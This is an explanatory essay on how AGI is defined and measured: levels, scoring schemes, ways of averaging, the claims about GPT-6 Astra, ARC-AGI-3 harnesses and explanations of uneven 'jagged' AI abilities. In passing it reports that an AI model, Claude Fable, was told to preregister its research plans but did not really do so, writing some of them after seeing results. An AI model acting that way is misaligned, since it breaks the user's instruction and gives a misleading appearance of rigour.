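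Measuring the speed of learning also requires a list of tasks and a weight for each. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, so they have not solved the problem of choosing the weights.

The two sides are closer on what current systems lack. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 Hassabis named learning among the gaps remaining before AGI. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, has likewise said that models still can't learn from experience.

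### The senses of "general" that remain

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system general has no definite meaning until one specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to measure success and what resources the system may use. He also proves that a system can qualify under one mix of tasks and fail under a slightly different one. Suppose the pass mark is 90 per cent and a system succeeds at exactly 90 per cent of tasks. It will fail if one task in a hundred that it can do is replaced with one that it can't. Any pass mark has this problem, which is more a weakness of the label "AGI" than of the system's abilities.

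Four senses of "general" are coherent, but they ask for very different things:

| Sense | What one must specify | What a system would need |
|---|---|---|
| Universal agent | A reference machine | A close approximation to AIXI |
| Universal computer | Nothing more | Enough time and memory to run any program |
| Broad performer | Tasks, weights, pass mark and resources | High scores now, without further training |
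| Broad learner | The same, plus starting knowledge and limits on practice | High scores on unfamiliar tasks within those limits |

Universal computation is so easy to achieve that it supports no conclusion about superhuman ability. No system could be a universal agent in full, and even AIXI would do worse than people in some environments. The remaining candidates for "general" are broad performers and broad learners. Either could in principle exceed people at every task on a stated list, and one obvious list is human abilities.

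If an AGI is a broad performer, the argument that it could build better AI requires that it can already do AI engineering. A broad learner may not have that skill yet, so the argument also needs an estimate of how much time, data and feedback it would take to learn it.

A machine that is a broad learner could become a broad performer more easily than a person could. Nobody lives long enough to learn every trade, but a company can make thousands of copies of an AI system and have each copy learn a different trade. The company would then have to combine what the copies learned into one system without losing any of it, which may be difficult because training a model in one field can make it worse in another, as Yang and colleagues found. If the skills can't be combined, the company has a large team of specialists instead of one broad performer.

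## Definitions that require matching humans across the board

Three proposals specify which tasks a broadly capable system must perform, which humans it is compared with, and what counts as a pass. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines a ranked series of levels. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts human intelligence tests to produce a score out of 100. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a system and a sample of adults on the same ten mental faculties. The 2023 and 2026 papers both come from Google DeepMind.

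| Proposal | Reference human | Pass mark | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder of levels | Adults who have the skill in question | For "Competent AGI", the median of those adults on most cognitive tasks | Physical tasks; whether anyone uses the system |
| Score out of 100 | A well-educated adult | 100 per cent in all ten domains | Physical skills; specialised job knowledge |
| Ten faculties | Adults with at least an upper secondary education | None fixed, but the paper discusses the median and the 99th percentile on all ten | Speed; creativity as a separate faculty; how a system tends to behave |

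### Levels from "Emerging" to "Superhuman"

Morris and colleagues treat performance and generality as separate axes. On the performance axis, level 0 is for software without AI. The other five levels compare a system with people:

- Emerging: as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults
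- Exceptional: at or above the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

The generality axis separates narrow systems, which handle a clearly defined set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range, including learning new skills. Deep Blue and AlphaFold were both narrow, though Deep Blue performed at the Exceptional level and AlphaFold at the Superhuman level. The chatbots of 2023 were general but only at the Emerging level. They wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did worse at mathematics and factual accuracy.

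Whether AGI existed in 2023 therefore depends on which level counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached, came closest to what most people meant by the term. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI has to be highly autonomous and do better than people at most work that has economic value. Morris and colleagues placed this definition two levels higher, at Exceptional.

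Morris and colleagues assign a general system to a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, not necessarily all. AI research could therefore be an exception even for a system at their highest level, artificial superintelligence. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" allows the same exception.

The reference group also changes from task to task. In a test of English writing, only people who are literate and fluent in English count. By the same rule, only programmers count for programming and only Mandarin speakers for Mandarin. Nobody has every skill on a long list of such tasks, so a Competent AGI would have a wider range of skills than any person, although it might be no better at each skill than the median person who has it.

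Morris and colleagues don't provide a test for placing systems on their ladder. They describe their ratings as approximate and say that classifying systems unambiguously would take a standard set of tasks.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues did specify tasks. They took ten broad abilities from the CHC model and gave each one 10 points. Their results for two OpenAI models were:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
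|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Storing memories means learning and retaining things from recent experience, such as the plot of a film or a colleague's preferences. GPT-5 scored zero for this, despite full marks in mathematics. Newer models have since replaced the two that were scored, so the totals illustrate the method better than they describe AI in late 2026.

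Each domain is worth at most 10 points, however far a system outperforms people in it, so the score can show that a system matches an educated adult in every domain but not that it exceeds one. Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately left out specialised know-how, because they wanted to measure the abilities of one educated person rather than those of a whole economy. A system could score 100 without knowing how to train a neural network, so a perfect score would not establish the engineering premise.

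A typical educated adult probably would not score 100. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the definition of a positive externality and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many educated people could answer one of these, but far fewer could answer all three. Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition does not describe an aggregate of everyone's knowledge, but requiring 100 per cent on a long list brings it closer to one. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

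### How the choice of average changes the result

Suppose one system scores 90 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth, while another scores 70 in all ten. There are several ways to combine the scores:

| Method | Nine 90s and one 10 | Ten 70s |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 82 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 72 | 70 |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | 70 |
| Minimum | 10 | 70 |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the reciprocals, so for the uneven system it is 10/(9/90 + 1/10), or 50. With a pass mark of 60, the uneven system passes under the arithmetic and geometric means but fails under the harmonic mean and the minimum. The even system passes under all four. Which system ranks higher also depends on the measure used.

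All four methods belong to one family, the generalised means:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p approaches negative infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

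Fourati objects that a system can look general by its arithmetic mean while failing completely at something essential. Fourati instead proposes a "coherence" score, the average of Mₚ over all p from −1 to 1. The uneven system above would score about 70. GPT-4 has a coherence score of 7 and GPT-5 has 24, calculated from the domain scores in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper. In Fourati's figures, GPT-5 has an arithmetic mean of 58, a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of 0.

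The low scores come largely from a zero in one domain. A single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, so GPT-5 gets 16 only because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Replacing its zero for memory storage with 1 per cent would give about 39. Fourati also simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. The arithmetic mean rises by only three points, but the geometric mean jumps to about 55. The geometric mean is useful for finding a bottleneck, but it is a bad measure of overall progress because it changes this much when one ability goes from nothing to poor.

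Fourati argues for penalising weaknesses because abilities depend on one another. People reason badly if they can't hold the steps in mind, and the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole. This is a good argument when the work uses every domain. But a system that translates documents doesn't need to hear, and a harness that saves notes to a file can partly make up for poor memory. The right average therefore depends on the job, as do the weights.

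Fourati also points out that the coherence scores are close to the models' results on some hard reasoning benchmarks. For example, GPT-5's coherence score of 24 is closer than its arithmetic mean of 58 to the 10 to 18 per cent that versions of it scored on a set of visual puzzles. This is weak support, because benchmark scores depend on how hard the questions are, and easier puzzles would have made the arithmetic mean look like the better measure.

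Because Hendrycks and colleagues set the pass mark at 100 per cent, the method of averaging doesn't affect whether a system qualifies as AGI. No domain score can exceed 100 per cent, so any of these means reaches 100 only when every domain does. With a lower pass mark, the method could determine whether a system passes. At 100, it affects only how close to AGI a system appears to be, but most people will read a figure such as 57 per cent as a measure of that closeness.

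*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores a system by its worst result in each family of abilities, not by an average, and a system reaches a level only if every family passes its threshold. The level it labels "AGI" also requires sustained, autonomous self-improvement. An AGI can therefore build better AI by definition, as Good's ultraintelligent machine can. Nobody could apply the label until they had seen the system improve itself, so the label would give no grounds for predicting that it will.

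### The median and the 99th percentile

Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

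Researchers would give people and AI systems the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools. The questions would stay private so that no developer could train on them, and an independent body would check the results. For each faculty, the researchers would then calculate the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms.

They describe possible profiles of hypothetical systems rather than combining the ten percentages into a total. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. One above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each faculty. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would, they write, match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range.

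Very few people could meet the higher standard themselves. Suppose the ten faculties all correlate at 0.5, about as strongly as ordinary mental tests do, and scores follow a bell curve. The chance that a person is above the median on all ten is then 1 in 11, and the chance of being at the 99th percentile or higher on all ten is about 1 in 100,000. In a sample of 1,000 people, ten would reach the 99th percentile on memory and ten on social cognition, but these would mostly be different people, and almost certainly nobody would reach it on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten, and the chance of reaching the 99th percentile on all ten would be 1 in 100 billion billion.

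A machine at the 99th percentile on every faculty would therefore have a better profile than almost any individual, but it would still fall far short of the best expert in each field. In a city with a million adults, 10,000 people would equal or beat it at reasoning, and a largely different 10,000 would do so at social cognition. Burnell and colleagues caution that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. They considered requiring the system to match the best score in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

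Their method also needs tests that are still in development. In March 2026, they reported large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They would test the whole system, including its harness, because that is what users get. They admit this is a little like deciding that a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

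In September 2026, two prominent executives said that AGI was here. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and cites Thompson's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026). Brockman also told reporters that users should decide for themselves whether Astra qualifies as AGI, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Chief*.

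Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* points out that he had made the same announcement before and suggests that he may want to sell the next generation of processors. A commercial motive is a reason to ask what he means by AGI, though it doesn't make his claim false.

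AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. It compared Astra against the tests researchers have proposed over the decades and found that none is generally accepted. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, it had only evidence from earlier GPT models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Their rule allows two complete failures, while the standard set by Hendrycks and colleagues does not.

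A model's score on a single test can depend heavily on the harness used to run it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 63 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The organisation behind the test warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

AGI Society also requires judging one system at a time. OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations within days of these statements. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. Crediting Astra with the discovery would combine the capabilities of two systems.

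Astra is at least an Emerging AGI on the ladder of levels, since the chatbots of 2023 already were. Calling it Competent would require results on most cognitive tasks. Astra fails to qualify under the score out of 100 if it gets less than full marks in any domain. Meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter would require evidence covering most economically valuable work, which benchmark results alone can't provide.

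In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed three researchers who had used the term long before the AI companies took it up. They disagreed about Astra too, and each had a different standard. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considers generality separate from the level of intelligence and thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. Joscha Bach looks at how efficiently a system learns, and says a truly intelligent one would not need to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel found that Astra does nothing he couldn't do, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His test differs from those above, because a system that does nothing he couldn't do might still do only a few of the things he can.

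*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tried a similar exercise on paper a few months earlier. It tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definitions. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on a hierarchy of capabilities, human intelligence tests or learning efficiency did not, and the economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so a second assessment might change the details. But the main reason the results differ is clear from the claim's wording, since it covers only "many" tasks and most of the other definitions require more than that.

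### Is a general mind allowed to have gaps?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reject the requirement that an AGI cover every cognitive task in their Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Chen told Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, that people wrongly assume an AGI must know everything and solve every problem, although no individual human can. He argues that if individual people have general intelligence, current language models do too.

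The four researchers describe three tiers of evidence rather than a single test, as one might when judging a person. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The middle tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. In February 2026, they judged that the leading models had reached the lower two tiers. Another group at their university had found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human in 73 per cent of conversations, more often than they correctly identified the real people as human.

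They argue that several supposed requirements for intelligence are unnecessary. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so intelligence doesn't depend on movement. People have false memories and cognitive biases, so confident mistakes don't rule out intelligence. A chess master who took ten years to learn the game can play as well as one who took a year, so slow learning doesn't rule it out either. This contradicts Bach and Chollet, who treat efficient learning as the essence of intelligence.

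Philosophers discussing the comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* found weaknesses in it. Daniel Story accused Chen and colleagues of changing the definition. He wrote that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss bodily control as an anthropocentric requirement. Their position would be more consistent if they listed the relevant tasks at the start, as the three proposals above try to do. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, points out a shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI" and objects more to the question than to the answer.

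Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, objected to judging by behaviour alone, since nobody would call a huge table of stored replies intelligent. *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to Nature, argues that a language model's known mechanism, statistical prediction of text, already explains its behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence. The same reasoning would imply that people were no longer intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the whole dispute to functionalism, the theory that a mind is whatever behaves in the right way.

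Whether a machine truly thinks makes little difference to what it can build. A table of stored replies that contained the design of a better AI system would be just as useful as an engineer who thought of it. But how a machine produces its answers affects how far we can generalise from a test. A person who solves ten varied problems will probably solve an eleventh, while a table's success on ten gives no reason to expect success on a question that nobody stored.

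Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short reply in Nature and a longer version as Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. Their strongest argument is that developers train for benchmarks, so high scores don't show that a system will cope when conditions change. In one study they cite, language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but stayed confident where the evidence was thin and people held back. They also discounted AI's success on isolated mathematical problems as a recombination of known techniques, a view that has become harder to maintain since the Navier–Stokes proof.

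They also argue that Chen and colleagues have weakened the original meaning of AGI. The history doesn't support this very well, because the term never had one agreed meaning. According to Morris and colleagues, Shane Legg and Goertzel popularised it for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, which is close to the definition in the Nature comment. An earlier use, from 1997, required a system to rival the human brain in complexity and speed.

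Chen is right that full coverage is too much to ask. Even requiring above-median performance on all ten faculties would exclude about nine people in ten. But people mostly lack particular knowledge or skills rather than basic faculties. Some never learned calculus or can't read music, but almost every healthy adult can remember what happened yesterday. GPT-5 could do calculus but had no such memory by the measure that Hendrycks and colleagues used. Human gaps are therefore a good defence of a system that lacks some field of expertise, but a weaker defence of one that lacks a basic faculty.

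In a discussion at Daily Nous, David Duffy compared the failings of language models to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory. He doubted that such deficits stop a person from being generally intelligent, and most people would probably agree.

Accepting this argument makes it harder to reason from AGI to self-improving AI. If a system can qualify as an AGI despite a missing faculty, then calling it an AGI doesn't guarantee any particular ability. Someone with severe amnesia may be generally intelligent, but few employers would put that person in charge of a research project that runs for months. Under a looser definition, AGI arrives sooner, but its arrival implies less about the system's ability to do AI engineering.

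## Whether AI systems reach human level on all abilities together

So far, AI systems have passed people at one ability after another over several years rather than at all of them together, and in late 2026 the best systems were still behind people on some.

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) traces the idea to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. Access to an AI model made them much better at some realistic tasks and worse at others that looked similar, so the limits of what AI could do formed a "jagged technological frontier". The models of that time are long obsolete, but the term is still used. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote of "jagged intelligence". The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* quotes him contrasting it with people, whose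 knowledge and problem-solving abilities improve together from birth to adulthood.

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* also argues that one skill can often predict similar skills in people but not in AI. For example, several models did much worse on school arithmetic problems when researchers added irrelevant details, such as a remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Models can be this uneven even though their scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly.

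### People and models on the same four scales

In August 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to put people and AI models on common scales. A single index such as Epoch AI's can't do this, because most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

The Lab's statistical model treats nine groups of people, from the average human to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the AI models. Each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has four loadings, a₁ to a₄, which set how much each ability counts, as well as a difficulty, b, and a guessing floor, c, which is 0.25 for a four-option exam. In the usual form of such models:

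expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)))

Suppose a person has an ability of 1 in puzzles and −1 in science, and an AI model has −1 in puzzles and 2 in science. A puzzle test has loadings of 2 on puzzles and 0.2 on science, and a four-option science exam has loadings of 0.2 on puzzles and 2 on science. Both have a difficulty of 0. The person should score 86 per cent on the puzzle test and 36 per cent on the exam, and the AI model should score 17 and 98 per cent. If both tests depended on a single ability, whoever had more of it should score higher on both.

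Because the formula adds the abilities together, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The Lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, as in process overlap theory, but the calculation did not converge.

Only 6 per cent of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six. Many different sets of abilities fit so few scores equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation at first found different ones. The Lab therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and committees at least as good as their members. It also assumed that a new AI model probably improves on the previous one in its family, although the data can override this second assumption.

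The first assumption makes some groups of people dominate others by decree. The second builds in a little of what the arrival premise claims, so the results are poor evidence on whether abilities rise together from one release to the next. They are more useful for comparing the best models with people on each ability:

| Ability | Benchmarks that define it | Best models, end of August 2026 | Forecast |
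|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, hard mathematics | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and remote-work tasks | About level with a skilled generalist | Above committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Above the average person, below experts | Level with experts by spring 2027, above top performers by mid-2028 |

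The fourth ability covers older question-answering tests. People scored higher than the AI models tested, but nobody has run these tests on recent models, so the results are very weak evidence that people still lead.

The science result may also be misleading. On one chemistry test, people with a doctorate in the field scored 43 per cent and the best model scored 81. But every AI model on this scale since 2023 scores above the human groups, even though the chatbots of 2023 were not better at science than scientists. The Lab concludes that these benchmarks mostly reward recall across a whole field, which no single person can match.

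Four of the ten final runs placed people differently on the scales than the other six did, and they explained the scores equally well. In those four, models were about to pass every human group at agentic work but were still below the average person on the puzzles. Such disagreement is unsurprising because there is so little human data. On one mathematics benchmark, the "skilled generalist" is a single doctoral student in computer science who doesn't especially like mathematics, and the "expert" is a student with three olympiad gold medals. But the four runs make the profile more jagged, so they don't support the arrival premise.

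The forecasts assume that progress continues at its recent rate. The Lab finished its work just before GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September.

### ARC-AGI-3 and where an ability resides

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games before launch, and people can solve all of them. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

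Astra's two scores on these games, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from harnesses that preserve different things, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other one preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history of the game when it gets long. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tried both at six settings for how much the model reasons:

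| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the second harness, effort makes almost no difference, and the lowest score is 34 points above the standard harness's best. Astra's main problem was therefore retaining what it had worked out. At the "none" setting, Astra presumably has little reasoning to preserve, so the condensed history probably accounts for most of the gain in that row.

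OpenAI had run a similar comparison in July on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and, in long games, its oldest moves too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Sol also produced a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn.

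The ability behind Astra's score belongs to the model and the harness together, so The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is half right. The harness added 37 points to Astra's score. But a harness that only stores and condenses text can't work out the rules of a game, and with the same kind of help Sol scored 38 per cent while Astra scored almost 100. The two scores come from different sets of games, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

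A harness can also do some of the work of solving a problem. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reports a score of 99.95 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with a harness that let the model search a log of the game and write its own programs. The same model had scored 30.2 per cent in July. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not a harness built for the benchmark or one that contains knowledge of its format. The Strands harness converts the game's grid into text before the model starts, so it may not meet his standard.

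The human players kept their memories from one move to the next, which is a reason to compare them with the higher of Astra's two scores. Testing a person under the standard conditions would mean erasing their thoughts after every move and leaving them a notepad. However, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and a person with a notepad could learn to write down the right things. The lower score therefore partly measures whether a model can tell what it will need later.

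Astra probably beats the average person on either score. OpenAI estimates from game records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. With preserved reasoning at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency.

But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and each is short compared with a job. Preserving a model's reasoning during a game gives no evidence that the model could learn from experience over months.

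### Mathematics at one end, taste at the other

According to OpenAI, the model Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove since the 1970s. The conjecture is that, in any network that stays in one piece when any single link is cut, one can choose a set of loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. In the same summer, Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC Prize's private puzzle games, which ordinary people can play.

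Astra closed that gap, but its results are still uneven. AGI Society lists scores of 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. These figures alone don't show that Astra is weaker at automation than at mathematics relative to people, since most people would score zero on the FrontierMath problems and might also do badly on the other two tests. AGI Society also notes that nobody has tested Astra on some of the proposed components of general intelligence.

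Some weaknesses of AI systems in late 2026 are hard to score. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He judged that Fable almost met his standard for AGI, which was an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer.

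One of Mollick's tests was to make a fun version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable made a website that covered all 35 major works on the syllabus and annotated the poems with Auden's own published remarks. Mollick found no major errors and thought the work would have taken people months. But the first version was a joyless 15-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also explained why a poem's rhythm mattered without checking what Auden had said about it. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but found none of them itself.

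Mollick also asked Fable for original research. Fable found that company registrations rose by about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17 per cent when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no comparable changes, which suggests that many of the extra companies did very little. Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but the paper ran to 182 pages because Fable added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. He had also told it to register its hypothesis and methods in advance, but it did not really do so, because it kept the plans within the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

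A third task was to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. Fable screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about public works projects before they went out to bid, and read the agendas of 201 local governments for the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business, so the test shows only skill at planning one.

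These are one person's impressions of tasks he chose himself, with no human competitors and no scoring rules. Mollick admits that he can't always tell whether a weak result comes from poor taste or a vague request. A web designer given the same instructions might also have started with a dull course. The request is harder to blame for the 182 pages, since almost any experienced researcher knows that a paper that long needs cutting.

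### Work that nobody can grade automatically

Fable did badly on tasks whose results a program cannot check the way it can check a proof or run a piece of code. For example, no program can judge whether a website is a joy to read. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that Astra was a real advance but expected it to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

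Experimental History's spring 2026 essay *Infinite midwit* goes further, separating objective intelligence, for problems with clear boundaries and checkable solutions, from subjective intelligence, for questions such as how to live a good life. The essay argues that the two are unrelated and that psychologists keep finding a general factor only because all their tests measure the objective kind. It says that AI lacks subjective intelligence and that this gap is as large as it was in 2022.

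AI could improve at both checkable and open-ended work even as the gap between them grew. If performance on checkable work rises from 40 to 90 while performance on open-ended work rises from 30 to 50, the gap quadruples even though open-ended work has become much better. Progress on open-ended work is also hard to measure because there are few agreed scores for it. The pace at which AI changes such work is a poor substitute for a score. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects on society more than progress in its abilities does. Mollick's tests suggest that AI has improved a lot at open-ended work since 2022. Producing a first draft of an empirical paper that impresses a professor is partly subjective work, since somebody has to pick an interesting question.

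### Proposed causes of jaggedness

Automatic grading is one likely cause of this gap, since reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers. AI companies also train models in taste by paying people to choose the better of several replies, as The Yale Review describes. This training is slow and expensive and depends on the taste of the people choosing, but it shows that Experimental History goes too far in concluding that subjective intelligence can't be trained at all. Training in other skills probably can't be relied on to improve those that are expensive to grade, since practice at mathematics improved even logic and puzzle-solving only a little in experiments by Yang and colleagues.

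A second explanation is what the training data contain. Gans models an AI system that knows the right answers at scattered points along a line of tasks and estimates the answers in between. If the gap between two known points has length L, the expected squared error halfway across is L/4, so wider gaps produce larger errors. Suppose gaps of length 2 alternate with gaps of length 8. The average gap is 5, but 80 per cent of tasks fall in the long gaps, so the gap users encounter averages 6.8 (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Users therefore run into the system's weaknesses more often than the average gap length would suggest.

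Doubling the number of known points shrinks the gaps to 1 and 4. The system makes smaller errors everywhere, but the long gaps are still four times as wide as the short ones and still hold 80 per cent of the tasks. In this model, more data of the same kind makes a system better without making it less jagged. This result assumes that new points are distributed in the same proportions as the old ones, but a developer who finds a long gap can fill it on purpose. Gans doesn't test this theory on AI systems.

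A small experiment shows how a gap of this kind can form. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small neural networks on an invented game. Each board has five columns of numbers, but only the first column's total affects what comes next. That total can switch a hidden mode on or off, or leave it unchanged, and the mode sets the odds for the next board. The networks learned to predict those odds almost perfectly on average. A simple classifier using the networks' internal numbers recovered the first column's total 97 to 98 per cent of the time, but the other totals only 5 to 10 per cent.

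So the networks had learned the part of addition that their task needed and very little of the rest. They also failed on some specially constructed sequences of boards, where their predictions were about as wrong as if they had mistaken one mode for the other. Giving them the exact totals removed many but not all of the errors, so incomplete addition was only part of the cause. Tsiokos leaves open whether large systems behave the same way.

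*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) attributes uneven abilities to the training process. Each training step changes the model's adjustable numbers in the direction that most reduces its errors on the training task. An ability improves to the extent that this direction overlaps with the one that would improve that ability. If the overlap is 0.9 for coding and 0.1 for long-term planning, coding gets 90 per cent of the step's benefit and planning gets 10. If the shares stay this unequal throughout training, coding improves more than planning.

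In the theory, one ability can help another if the two respond to similar changes, so jaggedness should be worst when training is concentrated and the abilities have little in common. The theory also predicts that measuring the shares early in training would forecast the final profile better than model size does, and that a larger model with the same narrow training goal would stay jagged. Nobody has yet reported testing either prediction on a large model, and the shares depend on which abilities one chooses to list.

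The remaining explanation is that models lack some faculty that people use to catch and repair their own mistakes. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, think that models learn metacognition, flexibility, lifelong learning and several social and emotional abilities badly because these abilities leave few traces in text. Developers fail to notice because they rarely test for them. Nearly all of the 37 benchmarks that developers used to launch three models in late 2025 tested other abilities.

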